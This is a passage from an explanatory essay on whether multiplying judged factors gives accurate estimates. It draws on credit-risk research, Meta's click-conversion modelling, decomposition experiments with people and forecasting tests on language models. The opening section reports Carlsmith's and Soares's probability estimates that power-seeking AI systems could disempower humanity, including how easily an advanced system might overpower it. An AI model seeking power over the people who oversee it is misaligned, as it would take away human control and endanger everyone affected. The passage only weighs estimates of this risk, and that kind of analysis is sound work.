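- The systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%, again about 5%. The second premise is less probable than its counterpart in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives. Carlsmith also estimated the chances of avoiding each step, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

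This agreement is weak evidence against bias. Carlsmith tried to make the versions consistent, and he doubted that the exercise did much because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would compare results from two groups, one that had seen only the long version and one that had seen only the short version.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of MIRI gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because of routes outside the three premises.

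Soares's figure is 17 times Carlsmith's. Both men used the same three premises, so the number of steps can't explain the gap. Soares's probabilities for the premises are higher by factors of 1.3, 2.7 and 4.75. On the log scale, the last premise accounts for 55% of the difference and the first for less than 10%. Soares attributes the gap mainly to disagreement about AI, such as how easily an advanced system could overpower humanity.

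### What one outcome can show

Trump's victory is limited evidence against the 1.6% estimate. In the invented example with a strong or weak candidate, the chance of winning was 11%, so a win is seven times as likely under that model as under independent coin tosses. Someone who thought the two models equally plausible before the election should give the strong-or-weak model a probability of 88% after the win. A loss would have barely changed their view, because its probability is similar under the two models, at 89% and 98%.

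Trump's win also doesn't show which mistake Silver made. Six independent stages, each with a 70% chance of success, give it about the same probability as the model with shared strength. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam blame the neglect of dependence between stages, while Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, blames the lack of a real statistical model and says that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Looking at the result of each stage wouldn't settle this either, because a nominee has passed all of them, which is possible under each explanation.

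One famous miss can't show that multiplying stages usually gives answers that are too low. If a forecaster makes a hundred well-calibrated forecasts of 2%, about two of the events will happen, and those are the forecasts people will remember. Kaufman notes that Yudkowsky offered only two examples, Silver's forecast and his own cryonics estimate, and that judging the method would take many more. Only Silver's forecast had a known outcome.

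When a chain stops early, its later steps remain untested. If the AI systems in Carlsmith's first premise are still impossible to build in 2070, there will be no catastrophe of the kind he describes, but we will have learned nothing about his other five probabilities. Soares expected most of humanity's chance of survival to come from such a delay. The absence of a catastrophe would be about four times as likely under Carlsmith's original estimate as under Soares's, yet it might not help settle their largest disagreement, which is over what happens once dangerous systems are in use.

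## What happened in lending and advertising, where the outcomes are recorded?

Banks and advertising platforms can compare a multiplicative score with what happened, because a bank eventually knows how much it lost on each loan and a platform knows which impressions led to a purchase. Records from both fields show that the factors depend on each other, but the errors in the total are far smaller than in the earlier invented example, where the total was 76 times too low.

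### Why defaults and losses rise together

In a recession, more borrowers default and lenders recover less from each. *The measure of model risk in credit capital requirements* (Baviera, 2020) gives the usual explanation, which is that many companies fail at the same time, so their assets come up for sale when there are few buyers and sell at a steep discount.

Altman, Resti and Sironi (2002), in *The link between default and recovery rates*, suggest a narrower cause for corporate bonds. Specialised investors with limited funds buy most of the bonds that default. In 1990–91 and again in 2000–01, the supply of distressed and defaulted debt was roughly ten times what these investors had money to buy. The recovery rate on a bond is generally its market price shortly after default, so a glut lowers recoveries directly, even without a recession.

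To test this, they took about 1,000 bonds, mostly American, that had defaulted between 1982 and 2000, and tried to explain why the average recovery rate varied from year to year. A straight line based on the default rate among high-yield bonds (those with low credit ratings) explained 45% of the variation, and a curve explained about 60%. Adding the change in the default rate since the previous year and the size of the high-yield market raised this to between 77% and 87%. GDP growth alone explained only 3%, which fits the idea that conditions in the bond market matter more than the general economy. But with only 19 yearly averages and several variables and curves to choose from, a close fit is weak evidence for one explanation over another.

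*The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates* (Altman, Brady and colleagues, 2003), a revised version of the paper, added another year and about 300 bonds. The default rate alone explained between 51% and 65% of the variation, and each extra percentage point in the default rate went with a recovery rate about 2.6 points lower. Regressions with several variables explained only 39% when they used a default rate forecast by a model from the rating agency Moody's instead of the actual rate. A bank calculating next year's losses has only a forecast, so it can predict recovery rates less well than the historical data suggest. The journal article that followed, *The Link between Default and Recovery Rates* (Altman, Brady and colleagues, 2005), covers 1982 to 2002 and reaches the same conclusion.

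The strength of the link between default rates and losses given default varies with the data. Altman and colleagues cite work by Mark Carey and Michael Gordy in which the correlation was close to zero over the whole sample. For 1988–98 alone, it was 0.45 for senior debt and 0.8 for subordinated debt, whose holders are repaid only after senior lenders. In Moody's data for 1983 to 2019, Baviera finds a correlation of 0.72 between the yearly loss given default and a transformed default rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.84.

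These results are all for bonds, and bank loans may behave differently. An investor who sells a defaulted bond within weeks has to accept the market price, but a bank can spend years collecting on a loan. The 2013 version of Reitgruber's *The Calculus of Expected Loss* points out that these long collection periods tend to mask the effect of a short downturn.

### How large the error is

Altman and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out how much the link matters for a bank. They used 250 loans with long-term default probabilities between 0.5% and 5%. In each of 100,000 scenarios, the computer drew one random factor for the economy and another for each borrower, all with a mean of 1. It multiplied each borrower's default probability by the average of the two factors and then drew which borrowers defaulted. The authors repeated this with three assumptions about the loss given default:

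- It is always 30%.
- It varies at random between 10% and 50% for each borrower, with a mean of 30%.
- It has the same range and mean but follows the economy exactly, so it approaches 50% in the worst scenarios and 10% in the best.

The table shows how the results changed compared with a fixed 30%.

| | Random for each borrower | Follows the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | −1% | +29% |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0% | +30% |
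| Loss exceeded in 1 of 1,000 scenarios | +1% | +31% |

Independent variation made almost no difference because it averages out over 250 loans. Variation that follows the economy doesn't average out, and it raised the expected loss by almost as much as it raised the extreme losses. According to the paper, this is especially important because banks generally assume that multiplying the long-term default probability by the average loss given default gives the correct expected loss.

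However, the 29% comes from assuming a perfect link between losses and the economy instead of estimating it, and from letting the loss given default vary fivefold. In the bond data, its yearly average varied only twofold, from 38% in 1987 to 77% in 1990.

The yearly figures in the 2003 version by Altman and colleagues allow a more realistic calculation. From 1982 to 2001, the default rate averaged 3.50% and the loss given default, excluding missed interest payments, averaged 58.2%. Multiplying these averages gives 2.04%. Multiplying the two figures within each year and then averaging gives 2.27%, which is the average yearly loss for an investor who held the same amount in high-yield bonds every year. The actual loss was therefore 12% higher than the product of the averages, compared with 29% in the simulation.

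Even the 10% gap depends on excluding one company, the oil company Texaco, which filed for bankruptcy in 1987 because of a lawsuit and whose bonds kept at least three quarters of their value. Including it would reduce the gap to 7% or 8%. Baviera's averages, standard deviations and correlations imply a gap of roughly 6% to 8% for the longer Moody's record.

### Averaging over years or over defaults

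The product of the averages is too low because it gives every year the same weight, even though far more bonds default in bad years. Weighting each year by its default rate raises the average loss given default from 58.2% to 65.0%. Multiplying 3.50% by 65.0% then gives 2.27%, the correct answer. Insurers follow the same rule when they average over claims instead of policies, and Tasche (2004) uses it for loans in *The single risk factor approach to capital charges*.

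An analyst who knows that defaults and losses are linked can also correct for the link twice. Suppose the analyst fits a severity model to all defaulted bonds together. Most of them come from bad years, so the model's average is closer to 65% than to 58% and already reflects the link. If the analyst mistakes this for the average over years and then simulates even higher losses in recessions, the expected loss with the bond figures would be about 2.51%, which is 10% too high. Fitting the default and severity models separately can therefore overstate the loss, the opposite of the error in the simulation by Altman and colleagues. Fitting them jointly avoids this, because the severity model can then account for the larger number of defaults in bad years.

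A bank can calculate its expected loss correctly and still hold too little capital, because capital has to cover losses far above the average. For a loan with a default probability of 1% and an average loss given default of 45%, the expected loss is 0.45% with or without dependence, but Tasche calculates that allowing for dependence raises the required capital from 5.9% to 7.0% of the exposure.

Baviera finds that a bank allowing for uncertainty about both factors would need 19% more capital for companies of all ratings if the factors are independent, and 38% more with the dependence found in the Moody's data. For companies with low ratings, the increases are 40% and 66%. Bruche and González-Aguado (2006), in *Recovery Rates, Default Probabilities and the Credit Cycle*, model how good and bad periods for credit affect both factors. They conclude that ignoring these cycles could understate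 the 95th percentile of losses by a factor of up to 1.7.

### Loss estimates for a downturn

Regulators responded to the dependence by requiring caution. The European version of the Basel II rules, which Reitgruber quotes, required banks to use a loss given default appropriate for an economic downturn. Banks also had to make conservative estimates where the borrower's risk depends on the collateral's risk, and use a larger safety margin for exposure where borrowers are likely to draw more of their credit when defaults are frequent.

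This makes sense for capital, which has to cover losses in a very bad year. But banks also use the product of the three factors to set interest rates and judge whether a business is profitable, and for those purposes it should be right on average. If a bank multiplies the loss given default of a bad year by the default probability of an average year, the result is too high, and the bond figures show by how much.

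| Loss given default | Value | Product with the average default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over years | 58.2% | 2.04% | −10% |
| Average weighted by default rate | 65.0% | 2.27% | 0% |
| Average of the three years with the most defaults | 71.7% | 2.51% | +10% |
| Worst year (1990) | 76.6% | 2.68% | +18% |

The high estimate also reduces the bank's capital, because the rules require the bank to deduct any amount by which its expected loss exceeds its provisions.

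Banks could instead update the loss given default every year to match current conditions. This would improve the forecast but could make it harder to get a loan in a recession. Altman and colleagues simulated a bank's loans using the defaults and rating changes of 1981 to 2000. In one version the loss given default was always 50%, and in another it moved between 40% and 60% with the default rate. The amount the bank could lend rose and fell significantly more in the second version, because its capital requirement increased when defaults were already reducing its capital. Most of the swings came from rating changes, though, and would have happened with a fixed loss given default too. Using long-term averages would reduce the swings but make the bank's risk estimate less current.

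### Testing the product itself

Banks usually test the three factors separately. Reitgruber, a risk manager at UniCredit Bank Austria, found no established test of their product, the expected loss, although many banks may see large differences between it and the costs they report.

One obstacle is that the factors cover different periods. Banks test default probabilities and exposures over twelve months, but loss given default covers the whole time until the bank has collected what it can, which may take years. The expected loss therefore combines a one-year probability with a loss that the bank may not know until much later.

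Reitgruber's solution is to use the bank's updated estimates in place of final outcomes. At any time, the bank has an expected loss for its healthy loans and another for loans already in default, whose default probability is 1. The cost of credit risk over a year is then

$$\text{cost} = EL_{\text{end}} - EL_{\text{start}} + \text{write-offs}$$

where $EL$ is the expected loss on all loans and a write-off is an amount the bank has given up trying to collect. The cost can be split into three parts:

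$$\text{cost} = EL_{\text{healthy, end}} + D + R$$

Here $D$ measures surplus defaults. It is the expected loss and write-offs on loans that defaulted during the year, minus the loss the bank expected on its healthy loans at the start of the year. $R$ measures missing recoveries on loans that were already in default at the start of the year. It is their expected loss at the end of the year plus their write-offs during the year, minus their expected loss at the start. $R$ is negative if recoveries are better than expected.

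His example has 10,000 loans of one unit each, made in year 1. In year 2, 200 borrowers default. The bank recovers 100 units in year 3 and writes off the other 100 in year 4. The correct default probability is 2% and the correct loss given default is 50%, so the expected loss should be 100 units. The table shows what happens if the bank gets either rate wrong, and the last column adds a case with two errors that cancel.

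| | Both correct | Default probability 1% | Loss given default 25% | 4% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, end of year 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| $D$ in year 2 | 0 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| $R$ in year 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $R$ in year 4 | 0 | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| **Total cost** | **100** | **100** | **100** | **100** |

The total cost is always 100 because the bank eventually writes off whatever it doesn't recover. Wrong estimates affect only how soon it recognises the loss. If the default probability is too low, the gap appears in the following year. If the loss given default is too low, $D$ is still zero, because the bank applies the same wrong figure to the expected loss and to the loans that actually defaulted. In this example, the bank doesn't discover the error until year 4. A good result after one year is therefore little evidence that the severity estimate is right. In the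 last column, the bank's expected loss is right only because two errors cancel, which we can see by splitting the gap into $D$ and $R$.

$D$ also shows an error that the usual test of default probabilities misses. The usual test counts every borrower once, while $D$ weights each default by the amount the bank expects to lose. Suppose a bank has 900 small loans that would each lose 10 in a default and 100 large ones that would each lose 1,000. It predicts 18 small defaults and 2 large ones, but 15 small and 5 large borrowers default. The total is 20 defaults, as predicted, but the bank loses 5,150 instead of 2,180. This is the severity-weighted probability error from the earlier section, and it appears in $D$ as a surplus of 2,970.

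$R$ is negative even if every payment arrives exactly as predicted, because banks discount future recoveries (count later money as worth less), and a recovery gains value as its payment date approaches. With a discount rate of 5%, defaulted loans of 100 and an expected loss of 60, $R$ would be −0.05 × 40 = −2. Downturn estimates make $R$ more negative. A bank has to subtract these expected deviations before it can tell whether its estimates are wrong. Similarly, cautious default probabilities make $D$ negative in an ordinary year.

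A bank can also hide a poor severity estimate by delaying write-offs. $R$ stays near zero as long as the bank keeps assuming it will recover most of an old debt. Reitgruber therefore recommends tracking how quickly expected recoveries turn into cash. He also suggests splitting $R$ by the number of years since default, because many early repayments can hide poor results on older debts. In both tests, a few large borrowers may account for much of the gap, and a change in how the bank identifies defaults would distort the comparison.

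Reitgruber illustrates the method only with invented loans, so it remains unclear how large $D$ and $R$ typically are at real banks.

### Clicks and conversions

Advertising platforms get their results much sooner and from far more cases. They usually estimate the chance of a conversion as the click rate times the conversion rate after a click. Every impression helps train the click model, because the viewer either clicks or doesn't. Only impressions that led to a click can train the conversion model, because nobody can know whether the other viewers would have bought something after clicking.

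That fits the definition of the second factor, but the platform needs a prediction for every impression before knowing whether the viewer will click, even for ads with few clicks to learn from. If one viewer in a thousand clicks on an ad, a million impressions give 1,000 clicks. At a conversion rate of 0.5%, those clicks lead to about five purchases, and chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 45%. Lenders have the same problem with very safe borrowers, who rarely default and so provide few examples of losses.

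The conversion model also treats all clicks alike. On Meta's platforms, a click can be a like, a comment, or a tap on the ad's main button, which opens the advertiser's site. Shen and colleagues report that button taps lead to conversions almost four times as often as likes and comments do. The standard model predicted too few conversions after button taps and too many after likes and comments. The two errors cancelled, so its calibration ratio over all clicks was almost perfect.

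### Is the product wrong if each type of click is?

The platform doesn't know which type of click it will get when it chooses an ad, so an error for each type doesn't necessarily make the product wrong. Let $c$ be the click rate for an impression. Suppose that a share $a$ of the clicks are button taps, with a conversion rate of $v_1$, and the rest are likes and comments, with a conversion rate of $v_2$. The chance of a conversion is then

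$$c\,a\,v_1 + c\,(1-a)\,v_2 = c\,\big[a\,v_1 + (1-a)\,v_2\big] = c\,v$$

where $v$ is the average conversion rate for clicks on that impression. Shen and colleagues use this to prove that an ideal model gains nothing from separating the clicks. If it knows the correct average for each impression, the ordinary product is already exact.

Real models don't have this information. Suppose 4% of button taps and 1% of likes and comments lead to a conversion, and the platform shows two ads equally often.

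| | Ad A | Ad B | Both ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button taps per impression | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Likes and comments per impression | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Actual conversions per impression | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Click rate × 2% for every click | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The average conversion rate over all clicks is 2%. A model that uses it for both ads gets the total right, but its score for Ad A is a third too low and its score for Ad B is twice the true value. An ideal model would use 3% for Ad A and 1% for Ad B, and both scores would be correct. The 3% would still be wrong for each type of click on Ad A, where the two types convert at 4% and 1%. Miscalibration by click type is therefore a warning sign, but the fault is that the model doesn't account for which ads attract which clicks.

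### What changed when Meta separated the clicks

Shen and colleagues' system, MARCO, predicts a click rate and a conversion rate for each of the two types, multiplies them within each type and adds the products. It removed more than 99% of the calibration error by type. The authors compared it with three other ways of giving the model information about click types:

- Training the model to predict the type as an additional task removed none of the error.
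- Adding data on past click types removed 1% of the error for button taps and 3% for the other clicks.
- Using those data to switch between specialised parts of the network removed 2% and 8%.

This comparison is less informative than it looks because MARCO was almost bound to do better. It produces a conversion rate for each type of click, while the three alternatives still produce a single rate for each impression. The paper also gives only the percentage reductions, not the original calibration ratios, so the size of the errors is unknown.

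The accuracy of the final product, measured by normalised entropy, is a better test. Normalised entropy compares a model's average prediction error with that of a model that always predicts the overall conversion rate. MARCO improved it by 0.054%, and by 0.223% after Meta's calibration service adjusted both factors. Separating only the click rates had no measurable effect, which makes sense because the two click rates add up to the original one.

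Much larger gains may be possible. Using the true shares of each click type gave an improvement of 2.268%. Without recalibration, MARCO achieved only about 2.4% of that improvement, or 4.1% with a click model five times as large. Its main weakness is therefore predicting which type of click an impression will get. Some of the gap may be impossible to close, because some of a user's behaviour can't be predicted before they see the ad.

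Meta then tested the system on live traffic by randomly assigning users to the old or the new scores. Conversions per click rose by 2.80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.50% to 3.10%. The effect was larger than the gain in accuracy partly because a small change in scores can change which ad wins the auction.

Conversions per click can also rise without more purchases. In the two-ad example, reducing likes and comments by 4% would raise conversions per click by 1.4%, although total conversions would fall by 1.3%. The paper also reports a 0.98% gain in "topline metrics" over several launches. This is better evidence that the change was useful to Meta, but the paper doesn't specify which metrics.

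The system works only if all its parts classify clicks the same way. Someone may like an ad, then tap its button and buy something. If the click model counted this as a button tap and the conversion model counted it as a like, the platform would multiply the rate of one event by the conversion rate of another. Meta avoids this by always using the first click on the last ad the person saw before buying, and by storing that choice in one place for all models. Lenders need similar consistency, because the default probability and the loss given default must use the same definition of default.

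### Why the errors were moderate

For the bonds, averaging losses over years instead of over defaults made the total only 10% too low. At Meta, the average over all clicks gave nearly the right total, and the errors were in the scores for individual impressions.

Advertisers can find such errors more easily than lenders can. Meta observed hundreds of millions of users and could test a new score against the old one within weeks. Credit researchers cannot run randomized experiments on recessions. Altman and colleagues had data on about 1,300 bonds, but from only 20 years, and bonds that default in the same recession are not independent evidence about how recessions affect losses.

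The errors in lending were moderate partly because a lender can rarely lose much more than the whole loan. If the loss given default averages 58% over the years and can't exceed 100%, the true expected loss is at most 1.7 times the product of the averages. Dependence can cause much larger errors when severity has no comparable limit, as with the number of deaths in an attack. It can also cause larger errors through loan sizes, which may differ by a factor of thousands within one bank. Reitgruber names large loans that default more often than predicted as one possible cause of surplus losses, but gives no figures for how often this happens.

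## Does splitting a judgement into factors make it more accurate?

Banks and advertising platforms can estimate their factors from records. Without records, someone has to judge each factor, and that person could instead judge the total directly. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the two methods by asking people to estimate quantities that few of them know but anyone can look up. Splitting helped a great deal with some very large quantities, gave mixed results for probabilities, and sometimes made the answers much worse.

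### Guessing quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970. About half answered directly. The others estimated the factors, including the country's population, family size, the share of families with a camera and the number of packs each Polaroid owner used.

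The authors measured accuracy by the *error ratio*, which is the estimate divided by the true value or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that is half or double the true value scores 2. They made 13 comparisons, covering five questions and three groups of students. Estimates made by splitting the question had the larger median error in only one comparison and were significantly more accurate in nine. The size of the gain varied widely, though. When students estimated the pounds of tobacco grown in the United States, splitting cut the median error ratio from 103 to 2.1 in one group but only from 9.0 to 5.7 in another.

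MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting an estimate into parts helps only with numbers that are both very large and unfamiliar. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper, randomly assigned them to answer directly or in parts, and collected 1,078 estimates for ten problems. The table shows the geometric means of the error ratios.

| Problem | True value | Direct | Split | Direct ÷ split |
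|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 |
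| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50.2 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement, but it gets that figure by subtracting the error ratios. For the area of the US, the difference is 33.9 − 1.7 = 32.2, and the median difference over the six problems is 19.8. Dividing the ratios, as in the last column, gives a median improvement of only three to four times.

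Even this result depends on the cutoff for "very large". MacGregor and Armstrong first defined it as more than seven digits, but changed it to seven or more after reanalysing older studies. The area of the US is the only problem with exactly seven digits, and without it the median improvement falls to a factor of 1.7. The number of digits also depends on the unit. For example, the distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches.

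Splitting made the answers worse for three of the four smaller quantities, but only the result for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant by itself. The answer for the fourth quantity, the coin, became significantly better. The evidence that splitting harms ordinary estimates therefore comes largely from one question.

The immigrant question shows how a split can fail. People had to start from the population of the United States, about 260 million, so to reach an answer of 2,800 their other factors had to multiply to about 1 in 90,000. Someone who put that share at 1 in 1,000 would have answered 260,000. Estimating the population was a minor problem, because the median estimate was wrong by a factor of only about two.

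### What the factors have to achieve

MacGregor and Armstrong name three conditions for a successful split:

- The whole quantity is difficult to estimate directly.
- The estimates of the factors have smaller relative errors than a direct estimate of the whole.
- The errors in the factors do not have a strong positive correlation.

Because log errors add, we can work out how much better the factors have to be. Suppose that a direct estimate has a log error with standard deviation $S$, and that each of $n$ factors has a log error with standard deviation $s$. If the errors all average zero and each pair has a correlation of $r$, splitting reduces the typical error only when

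$$s < \frac{S}{\sqrt{n\,(1 + (n-1)\,r)}}$$

The table applies this to five factors. It gives each standard deviation as a ratio, so "10" means that a typical estimate is ten times too high or too low.

| Typical error of the direct estimate | Largest useful error per factor, $r = 0$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

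If people can guess a quantity directly to within a factor of 1.5, they must know each of five factors to within about 20% for splitting to improve accuracy, and more precisely still if their errors tend to go in the same direction. If their direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, fairly rough estimates of the factors are enough. Whether splitting helps therefore depends more on the error in the direct guess than on the size of the quantity.

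Estimates of the wheat harvest met all three conditions, according to MacGregor and Armstrong. People disagreed less about the factors than about the total, and splitting the estimate cut the error by a factor of 6.6. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, they disagreed as much about each factor as about the total. The middle half of the direct answers ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000, and the middle half of the split answers ranged from about 4,000 to 550,000.

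Disagreement between people's estimates is therefore a useful warning of possible error, and an analyst can measure it without knowing the true value. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend first asking about 20 people an important question. If the top quarter of their answers averages at least seven digits, the analyst should compare how much people disagree about the total, about each factor and about the product of the factors. If they disagree least about the total, the analyst should estimate it directly. But agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since everyone may share the same bias.

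People's confidence in their answers is a poor substitute for this test. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who split the question expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Splitting made people slightly less overconfident because their expectations fell more than their accuracy did.

### From too low to too high

A large error can be mostly scatter between people or mostly a bias they share. MacGregor and Armstrong's reanalysis of a 1988 experiment helps separate the two because it first averaged each group's answers, which removes much of the scatter. For six very large and uncertain quantities, the average direct answer was still wrong by a factor of 99, while the average split answer was off by a factor of 3. Most of the error that splitting removed must therefore have been shared bias. For five smaller quantities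 that people agreed on, splitting increased the error from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.3.

Splitting can also replace one bias with another. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions of quantities from an almanac. Some judged the whole quantity, some judged factors the researchers had chosen, and some chose their own factors. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on calibration, whoever had chosen the factors. But direct estimates tended to be too low and split estimates too high. Many true values were above the 99th percentile of the direct distributions, and many were below the 1st percentile of the split ones.

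The ten problems in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment show a similar shift. At least three quarters of the direct answers were too low in four problems and too high in none. At least three quarters of the split answers were too high in three problems and too low in none. This is probably because people guess very large totals too low and very small shares too high, so a split that replaces a large total with small shares reverses the direction of the error.

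Splitting a judgement into factors can change how a risk score ranks hazards even if the average accuracy stays the same. A direct guess at the damage from a rare disaster may be too low, and a product of judged factors may be too high. An agency that judged some hazards directly and split others would then give too much priority to the hazards it had split.

The results of Henrion and colleagues also show that splitting a judgement doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, even when the factors feel easier to estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong report that people in that experiment rated the factors as easier to estimate than the whole, and that the researchers told them the population of the United States. In another experiment from the same year, by Hora, Dodd and Hora, splitting was more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, such as the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii,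 according to MacGregor and Armstrong. Three quantities are too few to show whether splitting helped because the numbers were large.

### Splitting probabilities

Unless an event is very rare, an estimate of its probability can't be off by many orders of magnitude, as a guess about a quantity of wheat can. Splitting an ordinary probability into factors therefore removes less bias, and much of the benefit has to come from reducing random error.

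In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) developed a formula for the random error in a probability recombined from component judgements, based on the characteristics of those judgements. They used it to calculate how much splitting a judgement changes its random error.

An invented example shows how this works. Whether a bill passes may depend on whether party B wins an election:

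$$P(\text{passes}) = P(B)\,P(\text{passes} \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(\text{passes} \mid \text{not } B)$$

Suppose a party has a 0.5 chance of winning, and a bill has a 0.7 chance of passing if the party wins and a 0.3 chance if it loses. The bill's overall chance of passing is then 0.5. If a forecaster's three judgements have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the result has a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with 0.1 for an equally precise direct judgement. Splitting the judgement doesn't reduce an error shared by both chances of passing. If the forecaster rates both 0.1 too high, the result is also 0.1 too high.

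*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) tested this kind of split in two experiments. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by judging the chance of a related event and the chance of the answer with and without that event. They also repeated the questionnaire to show how consistent their judgements were. The split judgements were more consistent and, by a quadratic scoring rule (a measure of the same type as the Brier score), more accurate. The paper attributes this to less random error and a weaker tendency to give overly extreme probabilities.

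A product score may not get either benefit. The calculation for the bill is a weighted average, which always lies between the two conditional probabilities, whereas a product of probabilities is never higher than its smallest factor. Suppose two steps each have a true conditional probability of 0.7, so the probability of both is 0.49. If each judgement has an independent error of 0.1, the product has an error of about 0.10, which is no better than a direct judgement with an error of 0.1. If both judgements are 0.1 too low, the product is 0.13 too low.

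*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) reports a study of compound events, which are closer to a product score. Thirty-six people forecast real events, some simple and some compound. The researchers calculated a second forecast for each compound event from the person's probabilities for its parts, using conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

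One reason may be that the parts were no easier to judge than the whole. Participants did about as well on compound events as on simple ones when they judged both directly, so MacGregor and Armstrong's second condition probably didn't hold. All 36 participants were untrained forecasters, and the result might differ for experts who know more about individual steps than about the whole.

The experiments' results therefore differ partly because they tested different calculations on different quantities. Splitting a huge total can remove a large bias, and averaging over two scenarios can reduce random error, but multiplying the probabilities of two ordinary events may do neither. The experiments also don't show whether people underestimate the probability of long chains of events, as critics of the multiple-stage fallacy claim, because such errors build up less over the short chains tested.

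### Tests with language models

A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues found few studies that had compared split forecasts with a control group's. The blogger niplav (2024), who quotes the review, ran a comparison on the language model GPT-4. The model forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, once directly and once by listing necessary steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Splitting the forecasts improved the average log score, where 0 is perfect, from −0.439 to −0.206. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gave to what happened rose from 64% to 81%.

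The direct prompt asked for a number without any explanation, so the gain may come from letting the model reason before it answered rather than from the splitting. niplav had expected splitting to do worse and afterwards suggested that it pushes probabilities towards zero but also leads to clearer thinking. On Metaculus, a push towards zero may itself improve the score, because only about 30% of the yes-or-no questions end in "yes" (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*).

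Bosse and colleagues tested a looser form of splitting on 500 questions. For each one, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read this material and forecast the main question, without multiplying the subforecasts. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it scored better with the subquestions than without them in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. The whole gain came from better calibration, while the model became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. GPT-5 researched the subquestions two days after the original research, so Gemini also had more and newer information.

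Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) test multiplication most directly, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They put 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates to open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high or too low has an error of 1, and capped each error at 5.

In six models tested with both prompts, asking for a short chain of factors reduced the average error by 0.20 compared with asking only for step-by-step reasoning. The factor prompt also warned about units and powers of ten, which may explain part of the gain. With both prompts, the model chose its final number itself.

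In another test, models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them. The average error was 0.54 orders of magnitude higher (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.72), roughly a factor of 3.5, than when the models combined the factors themselves. The share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Supplying reference values, such as the world's population, increased the error further. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose the wrong factors, and that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than one wrong intuition. A model that writes down its own answer can ignore an absurd product that a calculator would return.

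In 1975, Armstrong and colleagues suggested the reverse, that accuracy might improve if people supplied the numbers and a computer combined them. The models were mostly small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger models may choose better factors.

Averaging does little to reduce error that all the answers share. In the same experiment, 91% of the variance in a typical model's error was common to all its answers to the same question, and averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. Every model overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, much as MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to do.

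A more controlled way of multiplying did better in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). AI agents calculated a starting probability with a quantitative model, such as a model of stock returns, and then adjusted it for news that the model didn't include. Each adjustment multiplied the odds, which are the probability divided by one minus the probability. For example, a starting probability of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 1.5 for one piece of news and by 0.8 for another gives odds of 0.51, or a probability of 0.34.

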